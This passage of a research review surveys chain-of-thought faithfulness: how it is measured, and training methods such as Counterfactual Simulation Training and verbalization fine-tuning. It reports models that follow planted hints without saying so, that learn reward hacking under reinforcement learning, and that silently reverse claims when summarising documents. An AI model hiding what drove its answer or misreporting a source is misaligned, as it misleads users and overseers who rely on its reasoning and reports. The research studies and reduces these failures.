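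In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) investigated this with a simpler measure, also from Lanham and colleagues, which counts how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Some weak models nearly always pick the same letter, so their answers match whether or not they reason first. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the options and divided the original rate by how often the model still picked the same letter. After this correction, more accurate models looked less faithful, and accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the scores, up from 2.5%.

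Siegel and colleagues tested explanatory faithfulness and found instead that larger and more accurate models gave more faithful explanations. Whether better models reason less faithfully therefore depends on which property researchers measure. Even two measures based on when a model settles on its answer can be almost uncorrelated. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared a version of early answering with a measure of whether the model settles on its answer at the same point as its written reasoning reaches it, and found a correlation of 0.048 across 56 combinations of model and test.

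### Checking the score against people's judgements

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to label more than 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. The questions came from AQuA, LogiQA, TruthfulQA and a set of biology problems. The researchers then measured how well automatic methods agreed with the labels, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

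On the three datasets that Ley and colleagues used, early answering scored between −0.15 and 0.39 across four models. It did worse than chance in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. A language model that read the whole chain of thought and judged its faithfulness did better, scoring between 0.30 and 0.67 on AQuA and LogiQA.

The experts could not see inside the models either, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps or unexplained reversals. Another reader of the same text will tend to agree with them more than a test that ignores the wording will. Their labels are therefore not a final standard, but a measure that agrees with them less than expected by chance is still a poor guide to whether a particular chain of thought is faithful.

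Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalysed these labels and found that automatic measures based on the model's behaviour could partly distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning when the answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, none did detectably better than chance, and 69% of the unfaithful reasoning came with wrong answers. This is a particular concern for the LogiQA results, because GPT-3.5 and Llama both got more than half of those questions wrong in the zero-shot test.

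### Is the problem as hard as the study concludes?

Ley and colleagues conclude that faithful reasoning is inherently difficult to produce and will require fundamentally new methods. They also tried adjusting the models' internal activations directly, which worked no better than the examples. The limited success of three different approaches suggests there is no easy fix, at least for the models of 2024.

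But their results support a narrower conclusion, that examples chosen for their early-answering scores barely raised those scores in other answers. If the score mostly measures dependence on the text, the models might have become more faithful without the study detecting it, or less faithful while their scores rose. A harder test would use examples that show a model admitting what influenced it, and Hase and Potts built their training on tests of the model's own behaviour for this reason.

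Some recent papers still use early answering. *CASE* (2026) reports it as one of four measures and says a high score means the model depends on the complete chain of thought. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) treats a low score as a sign that most of the reasoning was added afterwards as justification. It also measures how models use hints, so its results do not depend on early answering alone.

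### Explanations in demonstrations

Two later studies varied the explanations in few-shot prompts. The 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues measured faithfulness with a test that doesn't penalise a model for knowing the answer. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. If it did, a faithful explanation should mention the new word.

In one example, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the task is to decide whether the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct first answered, with near certainty, that the text didn't settle the question. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model changed its answer to outdoors, with a probability of 94%. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implied this, and it didn't mention "greyish".

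Every prompt contained ten worked examples. The researchers always gave base models examples with human-written explanations, but tested instruction-trained models both with those and with examples that had only answers. The effect of the human explanations depended on the dataset. On one set of sentence pairs, the base models that imitated them gave the most faithful explanations, while on a set of commonsense questions the instruction-trained models did better.

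The length of the models' explanations may account for much of this. When the human examples led models to write less, the models mentioned fewer of the inserted words, whether or not those words had changed the answer, and when the examples led them to write more, they mentioned more of both kinds. The examples seem to have affected how much the models mentioned more than how well they picked out the words that changed the answer. Siegel and colleagues also warn that people and models may solve a problem differently, so a model that imitates a human explanation may describe a process it didn't use.

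In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) chose demonstrations by how faithful their explanations were, much as Ley and colleagues had done. But they measured only whether the model's answers became more accurate, so their results can't show whether its reasoning became more faithful. They tested four models on six sets of questions, giving each model six demonstrations with explanations it had written itself. They ranked these explanations with two automatic measures of faithfulness. One edits the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model switches to that answer.

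Compared with random selection, choosing the most faithful explanations raised average accuracy by about one percentage point with either measure. Choosing the least faithful lowered it by about four. The effects varied widely, especially in arithmetic. With the answer-switching measure, the most faithful explanations raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on arithmetic problems by 37 points and lowered Mistral-7B's by 41. On the other five question sets, the explanations this measure ranked least faithful raised accuracy by about three points on average.

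The two measures gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations. Some of this disagreement comes from the threshold the researchers set, which let one measure label only the top quarter as faithful. It is also unclear what either measure means for these explanations, because the demonstrations used questions that the model had originally got wrong. The researchers gave the model the correct answers and asked it to explain them, so the explanations justified answers it had not reached by itself.

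## Does fine-tuning pull ahead when its examples come from tests of the model's own behaviour?

Fine-tuning can improve reasoning faithfulness far more than it did for Ley and colleagues, who trained models on chains of thought with high early-answering scores. In February 2026, Hase and Potts published a method that checks whether a model's written reasoning lets a reader predict what the model will do, and rewrites the reasoning if it doesn't. On questions with planted hints, the method raised their score by 31 to 48 points. In a separate comparison, it beat the best prompts by 25 points for one model and 35 for another. But those prompts gave instructions or asked for more reasoning and included no demonstrations, so the study does not show whether fine-tuning beats few-shot prompting.

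### Training on reasoning that predicts behaviour

Hase and Potts call their method Counterfactual Simulation Training. One of their physics questions asks how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. The options are (A) four times as much and (B) twice as much, and B is correct. The training has five steps:

1. The researchers insert a hint. Here it is a note beside option A, written like a programmer's comment, which marks A as the correct answer and adds that the language model should not see it. Other hints give a professor's opinion or the user's own.
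2. They run the model on the question with the hint and without it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, answers A with the note and B without it.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the hinted question together with the first model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts how the first model would answer without the hint. Before training, gpt-oss-120b wrote only that A was correct, so the simulator had no reason to predict B.
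4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites the reasoning to mention the hint's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction, and with planted hints it almost always succeeds.
5. The researchers train the model to make the accurate reasoning more probable and the misleading reasoning less so. They then repeat steps 2 to 5 with the partly trained model, for up to six rounds.

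The loss for training example $i$ is:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -R_i \log p_\theta(r_i^+, y_i^+ \mid x_i) - \lambda R_i \log\left(1 - p_\theta(r_i^-, y_i^- \mid x_i) + \epsilon\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the question, $r_i^+$ and $y_i^+$ are the reasoning and answer that passed the simulator's test, and $r_i^-$ and $y_i^-$ are the ones that failed. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second is an unlikelihood loss, like the one used to train summarisation models to avoid unfaithful words. The failed examples have less weight because $\lambda$ is 0.4, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite.

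The researchers set the weight $R_i$ to 5 when reading the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. To find these cases, they also had the simulator predict from the answer alone. In most of the heavily weighted examples, the hint changed the answer, so too high a weight could teach the model to follow hints more often.

After training, the model's reasoning on the physics question includes the conclusion that the pull would double, a comment that the note "seems wrong physically", and a statement that the model will follow the note. The model still answers A, which is wrong, but a reader can now tell that it would have chosen B without the note.

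### How much did the reasoning improve?

A simulator could score well by always predicting that the hint made no difference. If hints change 35% of answers, as those used in training did for gpt-oss-120b on a general-knowledge test called MMLU, this prediction is right 65% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore use a score called the G-mean:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

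Recall is the share of hint-driven answers for which the simulator predicted a change. Specificity is the share of unaffected answers for which it predicted no change. The simulator that never predicts a change has a recall of 0, so its G-mean is also 0.

On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, training raised recall from 12% to 87%. The simulator wrongly predicted a change for fewer than 3% of the unaffected answers. If specificity was 97% both before and after training, the G-mean rose from $\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.97} = 0.34$ to $\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.97} = 0.92$. This 58-point rise is larger than the largest average gain in the paper, so the recall figures may come from a single run.

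gpt-oss-120b's average gain over five runs was between 31 and 48 points on each of four datasets: SNLI, two sets of ethical questions and one of legal questions. The simulator's score barely changed when it saw only the answers, which indicates that the improvement came from the reasoning.

The improvement also carried over to unfamiliar hints and questions. On hints absent from training, the G-mean rose from 35% to 70% for Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, and from 35% to 61% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. A 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss trained only on MMLU questions improved from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions.

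### What the prompts could and couldn't do

Hase and Potts wrote four alternative instructions for Qwen3-235B, asking it to start from general principles, to explain its reasoning exhaustively, to satisfy Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, or to pass the simulator's test, which the prompt described. Describing the test raised the G-mean most, by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. Instructions had little effect on how gpt-oss-120b reasoned, so they instead changed a setting for how much it reasons before answering. More reasoning made little difference, and the trained model scored 35 points above the best setting.

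Instructions can also make explanations worse. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines explanations in which a model tries to change its own answer by editing the input. When the prompt told models to pick out the important words first, their edits looked more like human edits but were less faithful to the models' behaviour.

None of Hase and Potts's prompts included an example of reasoning that acknowledges a hint's influence. A direct comparison would use some of the rewritten chains of thought from step 4 as demonstrations for the untrained model. This would be cheap, since a small version of the training costs about $6.25 in computing. The 11-point gain from describing the test suggests that models can already detect, to some extent, when a hint has influenced their answers, and demonstrations might bring out more of that ability.

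### Where the gains stop

The training did little for hints that argue against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on four hints of this kind, its G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. The model learned the training examples perfectly but did not generalise to new questions. Hase and Potts suspect negation is the problem, because earlier research found that language models handle it badly.

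Gains were also small when the two questions differed by something other than a missing hint. In one example, a parent has stopped taking a son camping "because he knows how to swim", and the model must judge whether this is a reasonable justification. In the second version, the son cannot swim. The model rejects both justifications. Before training, its reasoning on the first version gave the simulator no way to predict its answer to the second. After training, the model added that being unable to swim wouldn't stop anyone from going camping, and the simulator predicted correctly.

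On questions like this, training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, and its reasoning did not contribute to the gain. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly.

Another experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They moved the hint into the second question, so the model had to explain in advance how it would respond to a hint it had not seen. The model guessed in its reasoning which hint would come, and a wrong guess was useless to the simulator. The method therefore seems to work best when the influence is visible in the question and the model only has to mention it. Training on hints also didn't improve reasoning on the more general questions.

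*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports broader generalisation. It trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, using experiments that had established each edit's true effect. The models also improved on planted hints, which the training had left out. But predicting the effect of an edit when asked is a different task from writing faithful reasoning while solving a problem.

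Counterfactual Simulation Training usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Hase and Potts did not reward correct answers, and they expect that doing so would remove most of this loss. In one test on harder science questions, accuracy fell only from 90.2% to 90.1%.

### Explanations built by deleting words

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested whether training on correct answers would improve explanations just as well. Their models classified short texts and then named the word that had mattered most. Nobody could supply the true explanations, so they built likely ones by deleting words and watching the prediction. They calculated the influence of a word $w$ as:

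$$\text{influence}(w) = P(c \mid x) - P(c \mid x')$$

Here $x$ is the text, $c$ is the category the model chose for it, and $x'$ is the text with $w$ replaced by "[REDACTED]". $P$ is the probability the model gives to $c$ for each text. For example, if a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "I hate waking up early" and 0.40 when "hate" is redacted, the word's influence is 0.55. If no other word has more influence, the model learns to give "hate" as its explanation.

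Doi and colleagues trained two versions of Tulu 2, an instruction-trained model based on Llama 2, on about 50,000 of these explanations. Two other formats used the same influential words. In one, the model rewrote the text with the key word redacted, and in the other it replaced a word to reverse its own prediction. An explanation passed if the edit changed the prediction. The table shows the share that passed when the 13-billion-weight model judged whether tweets were positive or negative.

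| Explanation format | Before training | Trained on correct labels | Trained on built explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the key word | 14.0% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| Redact the key word | 11.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace a word to reverse the prediction | 30.3% | 27.0% | 59.5% |

Across two model sizes, three tasks and three formats, training on the built explanations raised the score in 15 of 18 cases. Learning to do a task well evidently doesn't teach a model to explain how it does it. Training on correct labels increased classification accuracy from 71–82% to about 90%, but it raised the score in only six cases, by less than four points each time, and lowered it in the other twelve.

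The scores remain low partly because it is hard to pass the test by changing a single word. Even the explanations built as examples passed only 30% to 44% of the time on the tweets. They were better than the models' earlier explanations, but far from perfect.

Training on explanations can also reduce accuracy on the task itself. In Doi and colleagues' experiments, both models lost 22 points of accuracy at sorting news headlines by topic after they learned to name the key word. This contradicts the paper's report of no serious loss.

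The word-naming format transferred best. A model trained in this format on tweets gained 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 on news headlines, and it also improved at the other two formats on tweets. Models trained in either of the other formats did poorly at giving faithful explanations on new tasks.

### Teaching a model to admit it is exploiting a hint

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) addressed a more specific problem in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, can teach a model to exploit flaws in how the reward is given. If a model learned to do this, the researchers wanted it to say so.

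Their method, verbalization fine-tuning, also starts by running a model with and without hints. When a hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, another model edits the reasoning that the first model wrote without it, because a hint often distorts the reasoning that follows. The edited version works through the question as before, then says that the hint is the reason for giving a different answer.

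Turpin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of hint, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded the wrong answers the hints pointed to. For comparison, they also applied the reinforcement learning to a version without the fine-tuning and to one first trained to ignore hints. The table gives results for the five kinds of hint not used in the fine-tuning.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Hint-driven answers that admitted it, before | The same, after reinforcement learning | Undisclosed hint-driven answers, as a share of all answers |
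|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Learned to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The last column is the share of answers that followed the hint multiplied by the share of those answers that didn't admit it. After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the hints almost every time, so the fine-tuned model's figure is about $1.00 \times (1 - 0.94) = 0.06$. Teaching a model to ignore hints backfired once the reward favoured following them, because the model relearned to follow them but no longer tended to mention them.

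Fine-tuning alone raised the admission rate only from 8% to 43%, and it lowered accuracy on questions without hints from 73% to 70%. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely claimed an influence that wasn't there (97% specificity). By the end of reinforcement learning, it mentioned a hint almost every time. That was accurate in this experiment, where hints nearly always decided the answer, but it would be much less informative in ordinary use.

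When Hase and Potts applied verbalization fine-tuning to gpt-oss-120b, it raised the G-mean by 5 points, while their own method raised it by 27. The size of the gap is uncertain because they were testing a competitor's method on a different model.

### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Two other methods try to make the answer depend on the written steps, which is closer to what early answering measures. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced one step at a time with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue from there, and calculated how much less probable its original answer became:

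$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the original answer, $r$ the original reasoning, and $r^{(i)}$ the reasoning after step $i$ is replaced. They then fine-tuned the model on continuations that had changed course, giving more weight to those with higher scores. They excluded the irrelevant fact from the loss so that the model learned to reason from a disrupted step but not to write one.

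The average score rose for all three models on all three sets of questions. For Qwen3-4B on school arithmetic problems, it rose from 0.59 to 1.12, which means that replacing a step made the answer about 1.8 times less probable before fine-tuning and about three times less probable afterwards. A separate measure, based on cutting the reasoning short much as early answering does, also rose in all nine cases. This makes it less likely that the models had only learned to react to irrelevant facts.

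The comparison may overstate the method's benefit, however, because Swaroop and colleagues' baseline was a copy of each model fine-tuned on final answers alone, and that training could have made the model's answers depend less on its written reasoning. They report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B's score on the arithmetic problems fell from 50% to 41%, more than their error margins can explain. When the training included no correct answers, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score on those problems rose from 1.33 to 3.14, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 39%.

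A higher score isn't always an improvement either. The original and trained versions of Qwen3-4B both correctly answered yes when asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an upbeat dance genre, at a funeral. The question supplied all the facts needed to answer. Replacing a reasoning step with an irrelevant sentence made no difference to the original model's answer, but it made the trained model's answer about 20 times less probable. The trained model's answer depends more on its reasoning, but an irrelevant sentence can now make it less likely to get an easy question right.

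*CASE*, from July 2026, comes closer to a comparison with few-shot prompting, because every model in its tests received the same three demonstrations, including the models with no fine-tuning. The method has two parts. The first is fine-tuning on examples in which the answer follows the reasoning even when the question is missing, contains a misleading hint, or would normally lead to a different answer. The second is a mask that stops the model from looking back at the question while it writes its answer, though it can still use the reasoning. Averaged over three models and four datasets, the results were:

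| Three demonstrations in the prompt, plus | Faithfulness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.46 | 70% |
| Fine-tuning and the mask | 0.69 | 75% |

The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines early answering with three other tests of whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Most of the gain came from the mask. The average was 0.65 with the mask alone and 0.44 with fine-tuning alone, which was slightly below the score for the demonstrations alone. Fine-tuning made answers respond more to changes in the reasoning and less to changes in the question, but it barely helped on the tests that remove the reasoning.

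The demonstrations in *CASE* were ordinary worked examples that nobody had chosen for faithfulness, so the result is little evidence of what better ones could do. The mask is also limited, because the model still reads the question while it writes its reasoning, and a hint can shape that reasoning without appearing in it.

### Why did these examples help more than selected ones?

Testing the model's own behaviour can't be the whole explanation, because Ley and colleagues also did that when they scored chains of thought by early answering. But they could only choose among chains the model had written. If a model never mentions hints, even the best of ten samples won't contain an admission that a hint influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct virtually never made such admissions, so they had to create nearly all their examples of them by editing.

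Hase and Potts compared rewriting with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own samples according to the same simulator. With rewriting, training reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. On unfamiliar hints, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged. The model could therefore learn from its own samples when the simulator judged them, but it learned more slowly and generalised less well than with rewriting.

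The failed examples probably helped too. The full loss penalises misleading reasoning and gives extra weight to the cases where the reasoning mattered most, and it worked better than fine-tuning with equal weights on every chain of thought that passed the test. Few-shot prompting has no direct equivalent of the penalty, although a prompt could include a misleading explanation labelled as such.

It also matters which model's behaviour the examples describe, since the same text can be faithful when one model writes it and unfaithful when another does. Hase and Potts, as well as Doi and colleagues, built their examples from the behaviour of the model they were training. The reasoning in *CASE* came from a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which may be one reason its fine-tuning did so little on its own.

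The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Mentioning a visible hint is a specific behaviour that a model can learn from a thousand questions, and Hase and Potts scored their models on the same kind of prediction they had trained them to support. Ley and colleagues used early answering, which can give even an honest explanation a low score, so a 35-point gain on one measure is not comparable with an 11-point gain on the other. Hase and Potts's gains were also small on the more general questions, where a model has no advance indication of what it will need to explain.

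## What else does each method change in the model?

Fine-tuning a model to be more faithful can make it worse at following instructions, recalling facts or reasoning in writing. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the weights, so it does no lasting damage, but the model may copy text from the demonstrations or answer differently when they change. Both methods start from a model its maker has already trained, and an October 2026 study found that this earlier training can lead models to misreport documents.

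### Faithfulness and following instructions

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models in two stages to see whether the second stage damaged the model's existing abilities. They first trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, to answer questions from passages and summarise news articles. It became more faithful to its sources, partly because it learned the prompt format, but its score for following open-ended instructions, as rated by GPT-4, fell by 37.9%.

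They also tried the opposite order, training LLaMA-7B, the model Vicuna is based on, first on the source-based tasks and then on about 257,000 general instructions and responses.

| LLaMA-7B | After source-based training | After instruction training as well |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Faithfulness of summaries and full-sentence answers | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Word overlap with reference answers | 0.34 | 0.32 |

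Faithfulness fell by a third while word overlap hardly changed, so a developer who checked only overlap would have missed the drop. Short answers copied from a passage lost only a little faithfulness. The prompts told the model not to add information from outside the passages, so a model that had become better at following instructions should have obeyed this one more often.

Answer length could have caused both results. Responses in the instruction data averaged 305 tokens, compared with 6 to 76 in the source-based training sets. Instruction training therefore makes answers longer, which gives a model more chances to add something unsupported. Wu and colleagues checked this by separating answers no longer than the reference from those more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness dropped substantially in both groups, though more in the long answers.

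Source-based training, by contrast, makes answers shorter, and GPT-4 may have given Vicuna lower scores for that reason. In a sample of instructions, Vicuna's score fell by 36.8% overall but by 22.0% where its answers stayed about the same length. Shorter answers may therefore explain up to two-fifths of the overall fall, although the instructions where length stayed about the same may also have been easier.

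These were small models from 2023. A program judged the faithfulness of the longer answers by looking for a single source sentence that supported each answer sentence, so it may have penalised answers that correctly combined several source sentences. The result agrees with a newer finding by Pandere and colleagues that instruction-trained models accepted a one-sentence false context less often than their base versions did.

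### Forgetting facts while learning new ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate about facts it learned in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer factual questions with no document in the prompt, varying how many of the training answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, its errors on other questions rose in proportion.

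Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. In the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned the question format and answered up to 93% of the test questions correctly. Once it began learning the new facts, its accuracy fell to 78%. A version trained only on known facts finished at 96%, so the new facts caused the drop.

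How much the model forgot depended more on the kind of new fact than on the number. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the invented names with random codes, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. They conclude that new facts interfere with stored ones when the model represents them in similar ways.

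The model lost less accuracy when the training data was realistic. After training on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on known facts was 2.6 percentage points below where it had started and 7.4 points below the highest level any version reached.

This is damage to factuality, because these tests supplied no source to be faithful to. The errors may still spread to other kinds of task. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trace the errors to changes in the model's attention patterns, which carry over more easily between similar contexts. The higher contradiction rate of the fine-tuned models in InterviewSim could have a related cause, since their training data also contained many new facts.

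### Ordinary training and written reasoning

A developer who fine-tunes a model only to give better answers may also make its reasoning less faithful. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained three models on medical exam questions, commonsense questions or school arithmetic. The medical and commonsense examples contained only answers, while the arithmetic examples included the working. The researchers then asked each model to reason step by step and applied three tests based on those of Lanham and colleagues:

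- They cut the reasoning short after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps.
- They replaced the later steps with meaningless filler.
- They reworded the later steps without changing their meaning.

An answer that depends on the reasoning should often change in the first two tests and stay the same in the third. In the first test, fine-tuning made little difference to GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct became less faithful after training on the medical or commonsense questions. The trends were similar in the other two tests. The result held for QLoRA matrices of rank 8, 16 and 32.

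GPT-4 may have had less faithfulness to lose, since cutting its reasoning short seldom changed its answers even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made all three models less accurate at arithmetic when they reasoned before answering, even when they were trained on arithmetic.

In one example, fine-tuning made the reasoning text much worse. The model had to choose a diagnosis for a man who wears contact lenses and has a painful eye and blurry vision. The fine-tuned Llama repeated, step after step, that he had pain or blurry vision and that this was serious, which could not help it choose between the options. The original model's reasoning read much better, but it described an ulcer in a photograph that the text prompt did not include. It also argued for herpes simplex keratitis and then selected herpes zoster keratitis.

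The effect may depend on the data and the measure. Ley and colleagues found that training on answers alone raised Llama-3-8B's early-answering score, which used the probability of the final answer, whereas Lobo and colleagues checked whether the answer changed. They did not test whether demonstrations would have restored the fine-tuned models' reasoning.

### Models that misreport what a document says

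In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues tested whether models summarise a document less faithfully when its claim contradicts their training. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that are identical except for the main claim, which is presented as the conclusion of a large study. For instance, one document says that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, and the other says on their stomachs. The model has to summarise each document in one sentence.

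A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim as written, even if the model adds a separate note disputing it. The main measure is:

$$\text{gap} = F_{\text{agree}} - F_{\text{conflict}}$$

All 22 model versions tested produced a higher percentage of faithful summaries for documents that fit what the model had learned than for documents that contradicted it. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with 99.0% faithful summaries for documents that fit and 66.7% for those that contradicted. A language model assigned the labels, and on a sample of 100, its verdicts on faithfulness all matched the majority view of five people.

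The gap was usually widest for claims about health, science and social groups. It almost disappeared for contested political, moral and scientific questions, on which the models had no firm answer. Training after the supervised stage, starting with direct preference optimization (DPO), widened the gap considerably. DPO trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after DPO |
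|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3, 8 billion weights | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3, 70 billion | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| OLMo-3, 32 billion | 12.3 | 24.7 |

DPO also made the departures from the source document harder to notice. When a document made a health, science or social claim that contradicted the model's training, the larger Tulu model stated the opposite without comment in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% after.

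Other models departed from the source more openly. More than half of Claude's unfaithful responses were refusals, and it reversed only 1.3% of the health, science and social claims. The gap treats refusals and silent reversals the same, so it is a poor measure of how often a model misleads its reader.

The invented documents also seem to cause more reversals than real ones. When Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation, the models were unfaithful to between 37% and 46% of the posts, mostly by softening the claims. Only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed a claim.

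Changing the prompt had mixed results. An instruction to report only what the document states raised faithfulness on conflicting documents by a median of 8.8 points across fifteen models, and by 17.5 points for GPT-4o. The paper's text reports that the instruction made five models worse, but its appendix lists one of them as unchanged. Without the instruction, Gemma-3 12B often reported a claim faithfully and then added a note disputing it. The instruction ruled out such notes, and without them the faithfulness of the model's summaries fell by 6.6 points.

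Asking for reasoning before the summary widened the gap in 17 of the 22 versions. For Llama-3.1-70B, it went from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude's gap stayed at about 32 points, but both of its scores collapsed, to 42.4% for documents that fitted its training and 10.3% for those that didn't. Its reasoning usually included an argument that the document was misinformation, so a reader could often see why the summary departed from the document. The reasoning could therefore be faithful even when the summary was not. GPT-4o's reasoning more often discussed the document's structure and did not mention changing the claim.

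The researchers did not try demonstrations, which helped with the false passages in the study by Minder and colleagues and might help here too. But claims about vaccines or ethnic groups would be a harder test, because safety training targets them directly.

### Copying from demonstrations

Demonstrations are meant to show the model how to treat a source, but the model may also copy their content into its output. For instance, if the demonstrations were other patients' summaries, one patient's medicine could end up in another's instructions.

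The clearest examples come from models trained with demonstrations in their prompts, which combines few-shot prompting with fine-tuning. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Contrast Matters* for translation and for turning questions into database queries or other formal commands. For each training example, they minimised $-\log p_\theta(y \mid C, x)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the target output and $C$ contains up to five demonstrations.

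The choice of training demonstrations made a large difference. Models trained with random demonstrations learned to ignore them. When a prompt later included a closely related example, these models gained little from it and often did worse than models fine-tuned without demonstrations. Models trained with the most similar demonstrations used related examples well, but they were usually weaker when the prompt contained nothing relevant, and they sometimes copied from the examples.

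When asked to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian, one of these models copied the translation from a demonstration about how much lactose each tablet contains. Another was asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report, and instead gave the Tamil translation of a sentence about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison. The two English sentences shared little except the word "Iraq".

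To measure copying more widely, Malu and colleagues attached every translation in the prompt to the wrong sentence. They included a paraphrase of the new sentence among the demonstrations, then checked how closely the model's output matched any translation except the one attached to the paraphrase. Models trained on similar examples scored highest. But one of the misplaced translations was the correct one for the new sentence, so a model that ignored the demonstrations and translated well could also score high. The two copied sentences are more convincing evidence, but we can't tell from them how often copying happens, or how often it would happen in a model without that training.

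Ordinary few-shot prompting is also sensitive to the choice of demonstrations, as Liu and colleagues found with film reviews. To measure their model's factual knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues asked it each question after several random sets of four demonstrations. For 23% of the questions, its most probable answer was right after some sets and wrong after others, although the demonstrations were meant only to show the format. Choosing demonstrations for faithful reasoning can also reduce accuracy, as it did for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA in tests by Ley and colleagues.

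### Finding the damage and undoing it

Problems with a prompt are easier to trace because the demonstrations are visible. One check is to search the outputs for names, numbers and long phrases that appear in a demonstration but not in the source. Another is to run the same inputs with several sets of demonstrations and look more closely at answers that keep changing. Once found, a faulty demonstration is quick to replace.

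Damage from fine-tuning may not show up in tests of the trained task. Vicuna got worse at following instructions while it improved on its new tasks. A developer therefore needs to test other abilities before and after training, including following general instructions and recalling facts the model used to get right. Someone also has to read the model's reasoning, where repetition like Llama's is easy to spot.

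Removing a LoRA correction restores the original weights but also removes the gain in faithfulness. To keep the gain, the developer usually has to train again with different data or a different loss. Stopping training earlier may take the least effort. Gekhman and colleagues found that the harm from new facts appeared late in training, so using an earlier checkpoint avoids much of it. Leaving unfamiliar facts out of the training data does too.

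If the model has to learn the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy with weights $\theta_1$, and continued training with a penalty for drifting away from the copy. Leaving out a temperature setting, the loss at each output position is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y_t) + \lambda \sum_{v} p_{\theta_1}(v) \log \frac{p_{\theta_1}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

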